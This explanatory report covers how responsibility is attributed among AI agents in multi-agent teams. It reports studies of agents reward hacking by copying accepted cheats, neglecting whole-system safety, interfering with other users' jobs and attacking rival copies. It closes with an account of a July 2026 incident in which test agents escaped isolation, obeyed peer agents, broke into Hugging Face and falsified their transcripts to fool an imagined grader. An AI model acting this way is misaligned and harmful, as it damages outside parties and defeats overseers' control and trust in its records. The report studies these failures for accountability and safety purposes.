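The researchers tested agents in four ways: removing an agent, swapping its model for another, rewriting its prompt, or asking an AI judge to predict how the team would do without it. In teams with a central orchestrator, removal concentrated importance on a few agents, since a team may not work at all without its orchestrator. Swapping models spread importance far more evenly. On a scale where 1 means all agents matter equally, removal scored 0.58 on a planning task and model swaps scored 0.93.

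The AI judge was unreliable. On the planning task, its predictions disagreed with the reduced team's results in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because it predicted success where the team failed. A stronger judge did no better. Most of the attribution methods above also rely on a model reading a log and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, so these results are a reason to prefer real reruns where they are feasible.

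The choice of combinations usually mattered less. Leave-one-out, which requires the least computation, changes one agent at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. The Shapley value, a 1953 formula for dividing the gains of a joint venture, averages over every combination. The two methods usually ranked agents similarly. On a set of office tasks, however, two agents had the same role, so the team did just as well without one of them. Leave-one-out gave most agents almost no importance, while the Shapley value included what they contributed to smaller teams.

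Lu and colleagues tested MDTeamGPT, a team of AI agents that gives medical opinions, by swapping the model behind each agent. The ranking of agents by their contribution to correct diagnoses almost reversed when the researchers scored the answers on medical ethics instead. A new model for the Specialist slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score more than any other swap. New models for the Specialist and two other agents raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points with no loss of accuracy, while removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. An investigator who wants to know which agent made the advice unethical therefore has to specify what each agent is being compared with, such as the same agent running a different model or a team without that agent.

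### Three agents, three errors

To illustrate these differences, suppose an orchestrator sends two workers to tidy a customer database. At step 1 it wrongly gives them permission to delete live records. At step 2 worker A wrongly marks the records for deletion, and at step 3 worker B wrongly marks the same ones. That night the database deletes every record that at least one worker has marked, provided the workers have permission. The harm therefore requires an error by the orchestrator and an error by at least one worker, and in this case all three agents erred.

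**Earliest decisive error.** If the orchestrator had refused permission, the marks would have had no effect. If only one worker had behaved correctly, the other's mark would still have deleted the records. The orchestrator is therefore the only agent whose correction alone would have prevented the harm. It also acted first, so under the 2025 rule the failure is traced to it alone.

The order of the errors can change which agent is blamed. Suppose the workers had marked the records before the orchestrator granted permission. If the later errors stay in place, correcting worker A's mistake still doesn't prevent the failure, and the orchestrator is still to blame. But Zhang and colleagues have later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, that would also repair worker B's and the orchestrator's errors, so worker A's mistake would become decisive, and worker A would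 take all the blame because its mistake came first.

**Earliest inevitable failure.** In the original order, failure is not yet inevitable after step 1, because both workers might leave the records alone. Once worker A has marked them, worker B cannot prevent the failure. Chen and colleagues' formal definition therefore assigns the failure to worker A. But their explanation in words shifts blame only to an agent whose job was to catch the error, and a worker may not have had that job, so the paper can support two answers.

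To compute the **Shapley value**, we add the three errors one at a time in each of the six possible orders and assign all of the harm to the error that completes it. In the two orders that begin with the orchestrator's error, the next error completes the harm, and that error is worker A's in one order and worker B's in the other. In the other four orders, at least one worker has already erred, so the orchestrator's error completes the harm. The orchestrator's share is therefore 4/6, or 2/3, and each worker's is 1/6.

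Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. In their election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each has responsibility 1/6. In the database example, the harm already depends on the orchestrator, so the orchestrator has responsibility 1. The harm would depend on worker A only if worker B had behaved correctly, which is one change, so worker A has responsibility 1/2. Worker B has responsibility 1/2 for the same reason.

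| Method | Orchestrator | Worker A | Worker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | Named | | |
| Earliest inevitable failure (formal version) | | Named | |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The numbers differ because the methods measure different things. Leave-one-out measures the effect of correcting one agent, so it assigns no responsibility to either of two workers who make the same mistake, because correcting one leaves the other's mistake in place. The Shapley value divides a fixed total among the agents, so a larger share for one means less for the rest. The degree of responsibility measures how close each agent came to being decisive. Its scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and here they add up to 2.

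If the lost records cost $60,000, the orchestrator's owner would pay $40,000 under the Shapley values and each worker's owner would pay $10,000. If the degrees of responsibility were instead scaled to add up to $60,000, the orchestrator's owner would pay $30,000 and each worker's owner $15,000. Both divisions are arithmetically correct, so the parties would have to agree on a method before they could use the result.

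Adding a third worker that makes the same error raises the orchestrator's Shapley value to 3/4 and lowers each worker's to 1/12. Each worker's degree of responsibility falls to 1/3. This is a numerical example of Thompson's problem of many hands. A company could make each of its agents look less responsible by running more agents with the same fault.

Timing can matter too. If the database had deleted records the moment a worker marked them, worker A would have destroyed them and worker B would have found nothing left to delete. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and one rock arrives first. In a model that includes the order of events, worker B would get 0.

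### What a causal finding can settle in a dispute

Such a result can narrow a dispute. A trace that includes inputs can show that the refund firm's agent was given the wrong customer number and didn't invent it. A rerun can show whether correcting the vendor's message would have been enough to prevent the failure. It may also clear an agent whose owner would otherwise face a claim. But an owner who argues that correcting their agent would have changed nothing has a poor defence if another agent made the same mistake, as happened with the workers in the database example.

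Under Richard Wright's NESS test, a legal test of causation, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The orchestrator's error and worker A's error are sufficient together but not separately, so both are causes. By the same reasoning, so is worker B's. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares this test with the approach to causation that the degree of responsibility extends. The degree of responsibility has some support from psychology. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that it broadly matches how people divide responsibility.

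The automatic methods aren't accurate enough to decide a case by themselves. Even the better ones name the wrong agent in roughly a third of the shorter runs and miss the exact step in about half. They can help an investigator decide where to start reading. They also assume a complete trace that no agent has altered, and later sections on the July 2026 incident and on record-keeping proposals show why that assumption is unsafe.

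Even a perfect causal finding would leave out what people knew. Chockler and Halpern account for this separately with a "degree of blame", which is the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and nobody knows which one of the rifles has live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thought every rifle was equally likely to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

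They also describe a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame may be zero given what the doctor knew, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about a well-documented side effect and checked. The formula works with either what the doctor believed or what the doctor should have believed, and the court has to decide which applies. The tallies of past failures are useful again here as evidence that a developer should have expected mistakes of that kind, which is Thompson's test.

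Tracing a failure to one agent doesn't establish who had a duty to prevent it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes finding which agent caused an outcome from finding who authorised the agent to act. It uses "diffuse causation" for emergent effects with no decisive step. In these cases, better records don't help, and only the agents as a group can count as the cause. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, both of which matter to moral responsibility. Knowing an agent's causal share also doesn't tell us who profited from the system or saved money by leaving out a check.

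For the misdirected refunds in the first section, correcting either the orchestrator's message or the refund agent's payment would have sent the money to the right person. The 2025 rule assigns the failure to the vendor's orchestrator because it acted first, but Chen and colleagues' rule assigns it to the refund agent if that agent had the job of checking the payee. The shop decided to use the system for gifts before any of these runs began, so its decision isn't a step in the trace and neither rule can assign the failure to it.

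## Experiments on teams of agents: effects that no single agent produces

Failure attribution means searching one run for a faulty step, but an emergent effect may not come from a faulty step. To find such effects, researchers give the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model, and repeat both many times. If the team does worse, the model alone cannot explain the difference. Three studies from late 2026 made such comparisons and also tried remedies.

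### A job that nobody had

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers tested the software on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The researchers told the models that the software should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No software could do both, because that budget covered treatment for at most 14 patients, so at least half the cases would be missed. The models had to choose between cost and safety, which the researchers measured as the share of cases caught.

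In the team version, a project manager agent split the program into eight modules and gave each to a coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

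A second task reversed the ranking of the models. The agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles out of 90, half of which were misinformation, and the false articles tended to be more popular. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company that had tested Mythos Preview alone, or tested a team of it only on the news task, would have had no warning of the problem on the sepsis task.

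The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for bystanders helping less when others are present. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had run the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the failure and ignored it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or named someone else who should fix it. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams, which fell to 4 points once the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing.

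This is good evidence of a link, but it doesn't prove that neglect caused the missed cases, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could have been due to chance.

The effect is emergent because each coder could do its own job properly. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrote other agents' work without being asked would be dangerous in a different way. But the manager had divided the program into eight parts without making anyone responsible for the whole. Testing each coder separately would not have revealed this gap.

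Srinivasan and colleagues also had agents write consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with things like predatory lending or evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did. There was also some gap with Opus 4.7, and there were smaller gaps with the other models. The comparison may understate the gap for some teams. When the prompts prioritized business, 124 of 150 single-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6 produced no proposal, so the researchers left them out. If those agents were refusing the work, the scores omit their most ethical response.

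### Cheating that passes between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that earn a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that cheated usually wrote code that deliberately returned the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 experiments covered about 20,000 agents, most running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

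When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of one another's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, rather than to working in a group. The sentence explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Testing a single agent with the team's full instructions would have revealed the problem.

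The next step did depend on other agents' work. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When one accepted cheat was visible, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

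Models therefore differ in how susceptible they are to a bad example, and a developer can measure this with one live agent and a prepared record, as Vaid did in most of the experiments. The emergent effect is the spread of cheating through a population. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. No submission carried an "accepted" label. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

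Every honest program had failed, so the cheat gave other agents a method that worked, as well as apparent permission to use it. An investigator who traced the cheating back to the first cheater would have found one real cause. Another was the automatic check that applied the "accepted" label, because whoever set it up had relied on a faulty test to judge the work.

### Separate agents for separate users

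The agents in those experiments shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that each work for a different person but draw on the same resource. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers sharing a computing budget, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, programmers sharing a queue for releasing code, and friends sharing a food order or a booking. In each, the paper compares one coordinator serving all the users with a team in which each user has their own agent. It tests up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen family.

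With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator completed 64% of the most valuable work the computing budget allowed. The team completed 30% when its agents could send messages and 7% when they couldn't. In the release queue, the coordinator delivered 92% of the best achievable value and the team 81%. In the clinic, when patients' details came in over several calls, the coordinator rearranged appointments for 84.6% of urgent patients and the team for 70.2%. For shared orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's particular request about twice as often as the team.

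The reasons differed. In the computing scenarios, many agents in large teams never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, lack of information was usually not the problem for Opus 5. In the scenarios with scattered details, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end for 80% of the patients Opus 5 failed. In the shared orders, the request had nearly always gone to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent acted before the request reached its working context.

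These failures emerge from competition between requests. The researchers chose requests that a current model could handle, so an agent tested with one user and no rivals would probably have passed. A good result for the group can also hide harm to one member, who would still have reason to complain. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs without it.

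Conflict can escalate when agents have incompatible goals. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model each had to translate the same program into a different language, and none knew about the others at first. They soon treated one another as saboteurs, shut down rival processes and locked accounts, although nobody had told them to attack. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end.

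### Which remedies worked, and where

The table lists the main remedies alongside the matching intervention points from the first section. For the sepsis and news tasks, the figures are average gains in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The figures for shared orders are for Opus 5.

| Remedy | Intervention point | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one coder as safety lead | Dispatch | Sepsis +26, news +1.5 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
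| Manager writes a safety specification for all coders | Handoff | Sepsis +15, news +5 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Lead and specification together | Dispatch and handoff | Sepsis +32, news +8.5 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| Group chat | Shared services | Sepsis +12.5, news +4 | Srinivasan and colleagues |
| AI reviewer rejects cheats | Combination of results | 34% of agents who then saw the cheat still cheated | Vaid |
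| Record notes that an audit reversed the acceptance | Shared services | Copying fell from 96% to 68% | Vaid |
| Honest agent posts a warning in the chat about an unlabelled cheat | Shared services | Cheating fell from 64% to 21% | Vaid |
| Only a lead may place the order | Dispatch | 47% of failed orders succeeded on a rerun, against 46% with no change | Paliskara and colleagues |
| Software blocks the order until the agent has read its messages | Shared services | 73%, against 46% with no change | Paliskara and colleagues |

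The safety lead and the specification worked best together. The lead alone had almost no effect on the news task, and the specification alone gave modest, uneven gains. Even with both, Opus 4.6 teams scored 8 points below a single agent on news. The two remedies seem to work differently, since the lead made it more likely that an agent would test the whole program and repair it, while the specification had little effect on testing and probably made coders more cautious within their own modules.

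Having coders review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did appointing separate reviewers or having the manager review everything, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole, but this did not close the gap. The successful lead was the only agent assigned the job and could change any file. Whoever writes the manager's instructions controls both conditions.

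The timing of a warning against cheating mattered more than its content. After the same warning in the chat, 82% of agents cheated when the record had already labelled the cheat "accepted", compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A second warning reduced cheating further. With one cheater in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. An honest agent's objection had almost no effect when the agent left it as a note in the record instead of in the chat.

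Agents copied a rejected cheat 34% of the time, compared with 94% for an accepted one, but 34% is still about five times the cheating rate among agents working alone. The reviewer approved just 1 cheat in 172, but the rejected code stayed where other agents could read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting it would stop the spread. Handing the work to a fresh agent may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation. A fresh agent that received only written notes did so 39% of the time, not much above the 32% for agents that had never seen a cheat.

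Paliskara and colleagues found that the right fix depended on the cause of the failure. Adding a lead helped computing teams of every size, because nobody had been setting priorities, but it did not help with shared orders, where the problem was unread messages. In the clinic, telling every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. None of the three studies tested halting a whole run.

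### Who should test the team

If these effects appear only when the agents work together, there is a strong argument that whoever composes the team should test it, because only that party has all the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says to "test the system, not its components", and gives the job to the deploying organisation when it governs every agent. In the example of the imaginary shop with the misdirected refunds, the vendor had no particular reason to think about gifts, and the refund firm saw only customer numbers. The shop could have found the fault by placing one test order for a gift, having the recipient return it, and checking who received the refund.

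Model developers cannot do this for their customers. Mythos Preview's gap was 59 points on one task and 3 on another, so customers could not know what to expect from a single figure. Few developers publish anything of the kind. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) found only one multi-agent test in the reports that developers issue with new models, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5.

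But developers still bear some responsibility. Deployers did not create the difference between GPT-5.6-luna, which nearly always copied an accepted cheat, and Claude Opus 5.5, which never did. A developer can test for this copying before release by showing its model other agents' graded work, as Vaid recommends.

Testing teams of agents is expensive. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once, with teams of Opus 5 agents, takes about 3.4 billion tokens. A small business could not afford that, but it could afford a few well-chosen tests like the gift order. A vendor that sells the same orchestration to hundreds of shops can spread the cost, so it seems reasonable to expect the vendor to test the arrangement they share and each shop to test what is unusual about its own business.

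The more serious objection is that there may be no composer. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, points out that liability rules assume a single agent, while orchestrators now delegate to agents built by different companies. Someone still chose the orchestrator in that case, but when patients' agents use the same clinic calendar, nobody chose the combination. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a shared workspace may not have a team lead.

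Usually, though, somebody runs the workspace. The best remedy for the shared orders was a change to the ordering software, which its operator could make without knowing whose agents would use it. The operator could also test the service with stand-in agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this as an acceptable fallback but less reliable than joint testing, in which an agreement obliges all the owners to bring their real agents to a shared test environment. On the open internet there may be no such agreement and no operator with enough control, and there the argument fails.

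Where there is a composer, these studies make ignorance a weaker excuse. Under Thompson's test, a company that now divides a dangerous job among agents without assigning any of them to check the whole would find it hard to claim it had no reason to expect trouble.

### From simulated tasks to real ones

The sizes of these effects probably won't carry over to deployed systems. Srinivasan and colleagues set goals that conflicted by design, so their results show what teams do when they have to choose but not how often teams face such a choice. On the news task, neither goal was achievable even separately. Only 45 of the 90 articles were sound, so any full list of 50 was at least 10% misinformation, twice the permitted share. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test. Part of the trouble with shared orders came from how the researchers'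 software delivered messages, which another product might deliver sooner.

All the agents in a team also ran on the same model, which made them unusually alike. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more because they will have different histories and developers. Comparisons between models are also fragile. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

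The direction of the effects is more believable, since three research groups found under quite different conditions that agents behave worse in groups. Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Anderson recounts that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue.

Australian firms and others consulted for *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* in mid-2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. In their customer-service systems, often only one agent was active at a time, and it received the whole conversation from the one before, so effects like these had little chance to arise. Programming tools were the exception, because they already split a job among several workers at once, much as the project manager did with the sepsis software.

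## The July 2026 incident: OpenAI's agents organise themselves and attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages. They then divided up work, recruited helpers and gave one another orders, forming an orchestration layer that nobody had designed.

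Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from two accounts published on 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI, summarised in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs.

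### From a test to a break-in

The ExploitGym test gives an agent a program with a known security weakness. The agent must use that particular weakness to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the full hacking ability of its models, so it switched off some of the safeguards included in the versions its customers use. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and its own closed-off computer. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

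The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, nobody can reach the flag through the specified weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

The agents could install software from Artifactory, an internal store that OpenAI ran for them. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help there, where other agents would come across it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using Artifactory as a message board. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 had joined, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

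The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and expected a grader to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. OpenAI had installed no such grader, so they could have had a perfect score at once, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive one. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that they went on coordinating even after they had the answers.

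Many of the agents hoped Hugging Face held clues about the grader. Agents had already exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login credentials on a public page. On 11 July agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. They ran commands on dozens of servers, copied private data and downloaded four private collections of source code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

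### An orchestrator that appointed itself

On the morning of 9 July, an agent joined the message board with the same task as the board's founder but a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and left the research to it. The new agent reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and it became a key coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing the attack.

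Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample was so small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. An agent several handoffs away might have had no information about whose plan it was carrying out.

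OpenAI's staff had asked each agent to solve one ExploitGym task, but these delegation chains began with an agent that had given itself a new project. Tracing them back would not lead to a person who wanted Hugging Face broken into.

Like the lead agent in Anthropic's Research system, the coordinator split up the work and tried to avoid duplicated effort. But it could not start the other agents, limit their tools or shut them down, so it had to rely on persuasion.

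An experiment could wreck the run of the agent that carried it out, so the coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer reasoned that "We should obey collective" but then tried to delay for two hours. Another agent told it that its own score was already lost, that the results could help hundreds of others, and that it should "please honor commit". The volunteer appears to have given in. Other agents talked a second volunteer into ending its run even though it had a very large budget left.

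The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment. Each shared item could have an "owner". An agent could use HOLD to ask the others to leave something alone, and VETO or STOP to block or end a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed had disappeared and its owner was not answering. A teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown to allow time for a veto, and then put the copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

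At other times the rules had little effect. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections before taking a risky step. Another complained on the board that a rival had ignored its requests to pause. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Nineteen published keys, and they signed 429 messages that day. A valid signature proved which agent had sent an order, but not that the sender had any right to give it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

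### Orders, examples and doubts

OpenAI describes agents that followed a peer's orders while doubting the attack itself. One of the attack's coordinators told the "swarm" to hold while it prepared to copy a dataset out of Hugging Face. Other agents reasoned that they should wait for its permission. In the same discussion, an agent observed that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". Another agent paused after recognising that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. A peer then posted GO and gave it a six-minute deadline.

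OpenAI concludes that its agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. The agents that gave orders had no authority over anyone, so under the company's Model Spec their orders were only information, but many agents obeyed them.

Orders explain only part of the attack. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By its count, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, 21 mentioned helping their peers, and 97 were seeking information about the grader or access to it. The investigators did not check these labels closely. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, saying that its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. Agents in Vaid's experiments copied a teammate's cheating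 in much the same way.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another stayed in the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. Two others were already using a computer that other agents had hacked when one of them proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. The other vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system.

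The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning a human. They found between three and six, but none of them did so. Some thought reporting was not their job, others saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. It would have been easy to give every agent a simple way to call for a person, although agents that never looked for one might not have used it.

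It would be hard to pick out one agent to blame. The founder of the main board is an obvious candidate, but other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, so there would probably have been a substitute. The coordinator did little to direct the attack on Hugging Face. Correcting any one agent would probably have changed little, so leave-one-out would assign almost no responsibility to any of the 700. It is more useful to ask who created the conditions in which so many agents behaved alike.

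### The part that training played

OpenAI trains its leading models to work in teams. With the company's official collaboration tool, a model can start a few sub-agents, give them tasks and exchange information with them. OpenAI believes the agents generalised from this training and looked for collaborators even without the tool.

The company supports this with a review of the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note in a shared system, often as a memory aid, and another agent found it and realised that there were other agents. Training rewarded this when it helped the agents finish their tasks. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, rose sharply.

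The explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking back at old runs. OpenAI does not report training a similar model without the teamwork and comparing the two. Other habits also contributed. The research model had learned to be unusually persistent, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or probing the systems around them.

OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The combination may have been rare, and nobody designed the orchestration, but each condition came from a decision within OpenAI's control. The company chose the test, gave some agents budgets that lasted for days, trained the model to persist and collaborate, and connected the agents to a store that did not keep its users apart.

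### Seven weeks of warnings

There was no official orchestrator, so the usual checks on dispatch, handoffs and combined results did not exist. OpenAI could intervene mainly through the shared store or by halting the runs, and it had reason to do so well before the attack.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in Artifactory, where agents had been leaving notes for one another since 12 May. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI did not stop the training, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the team had seen or why it mattered.

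On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff investigated, traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and recognised that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they used it for another week.

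This was probably the best chance that OpenAI missed. The alarm had worked, people had correctly identified what the agents were doing, and they could have stopped one test with little disruption.

Late on 4 July, the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went out of service. Responders found the intrusion the next day, took Artifactory offline and rebuilt it. They also removed the credential the agents had been sharing and blocked the weakness that had given them administrator access. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Soon after midnight, agents were on the internet again, and by the afternoon of 8 July they had a new way to leave messages.

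The repair dealt with one route into one system, but the agents still had impossible tasks and long budgets, and they still tended to look for one another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not grasp the message board's significance, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. In August the company was still reviewing how its staff had handled these signals.

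OpenAI played no known part in ending the attack on Hugging Face. Many agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents had returned to attacking OpenAI. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. A later run can therefore continue the work of one that has ended. A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC that day, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs more than five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords,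 and took control of one of the machines that ran Artifactory. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day.

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had watched agents build their own network, so the excuse that nobody could have expected this would fail Thompson's test. OpenAI might still have been able to make that argument in early May.

### Shared logins and altered transcripts

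An investigator could tell from Artifactory's access logs that some agent had logged in, but not which one, because many of OpenAI's research workloads had used the same credential. After OpenAI withdrew that credential, agents built the July message board through requests that needed no login. They signed their messages with names they had made up, and any agent could post under any name.

Wijk and colleagues therefore had to match messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and their success depended on the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The first set of about 285 covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. With about 1,300, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the others to a particular agent. Fuller records also helped in Chen and colleagues' much smaller experiments.

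The transcripts were not wholly reliable either. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, an agent had falsified part of the record of what its commands did. In one, a command that should have returned the word REAL returned SPOOFTEST. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious trial. The agents hoped to fool an imagined grader and showed little interest in fooling people. But more skilful alterations would have been harder to spot, and the investigators cannot rule out that they missed some.

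OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues describe specific false entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself had supplied. Their version is more convincing unless the graders and monitors read a different record, and neither account makes clear whether they do.

The transcripts also had gaps, because when an agent's computer reset itself, part of the agent's transcript disappeared along with its memory. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember writing. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it. The estimates they could check were off by a median of 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. A mistake that large could change which action is blamed under a rule that picks the earliest decisive error.

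Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. One did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Another suggested that this act was less worrying because it had been approved on the message board. The investigators did not catch the analysts in any outright lies, but they are not confident that they would have.

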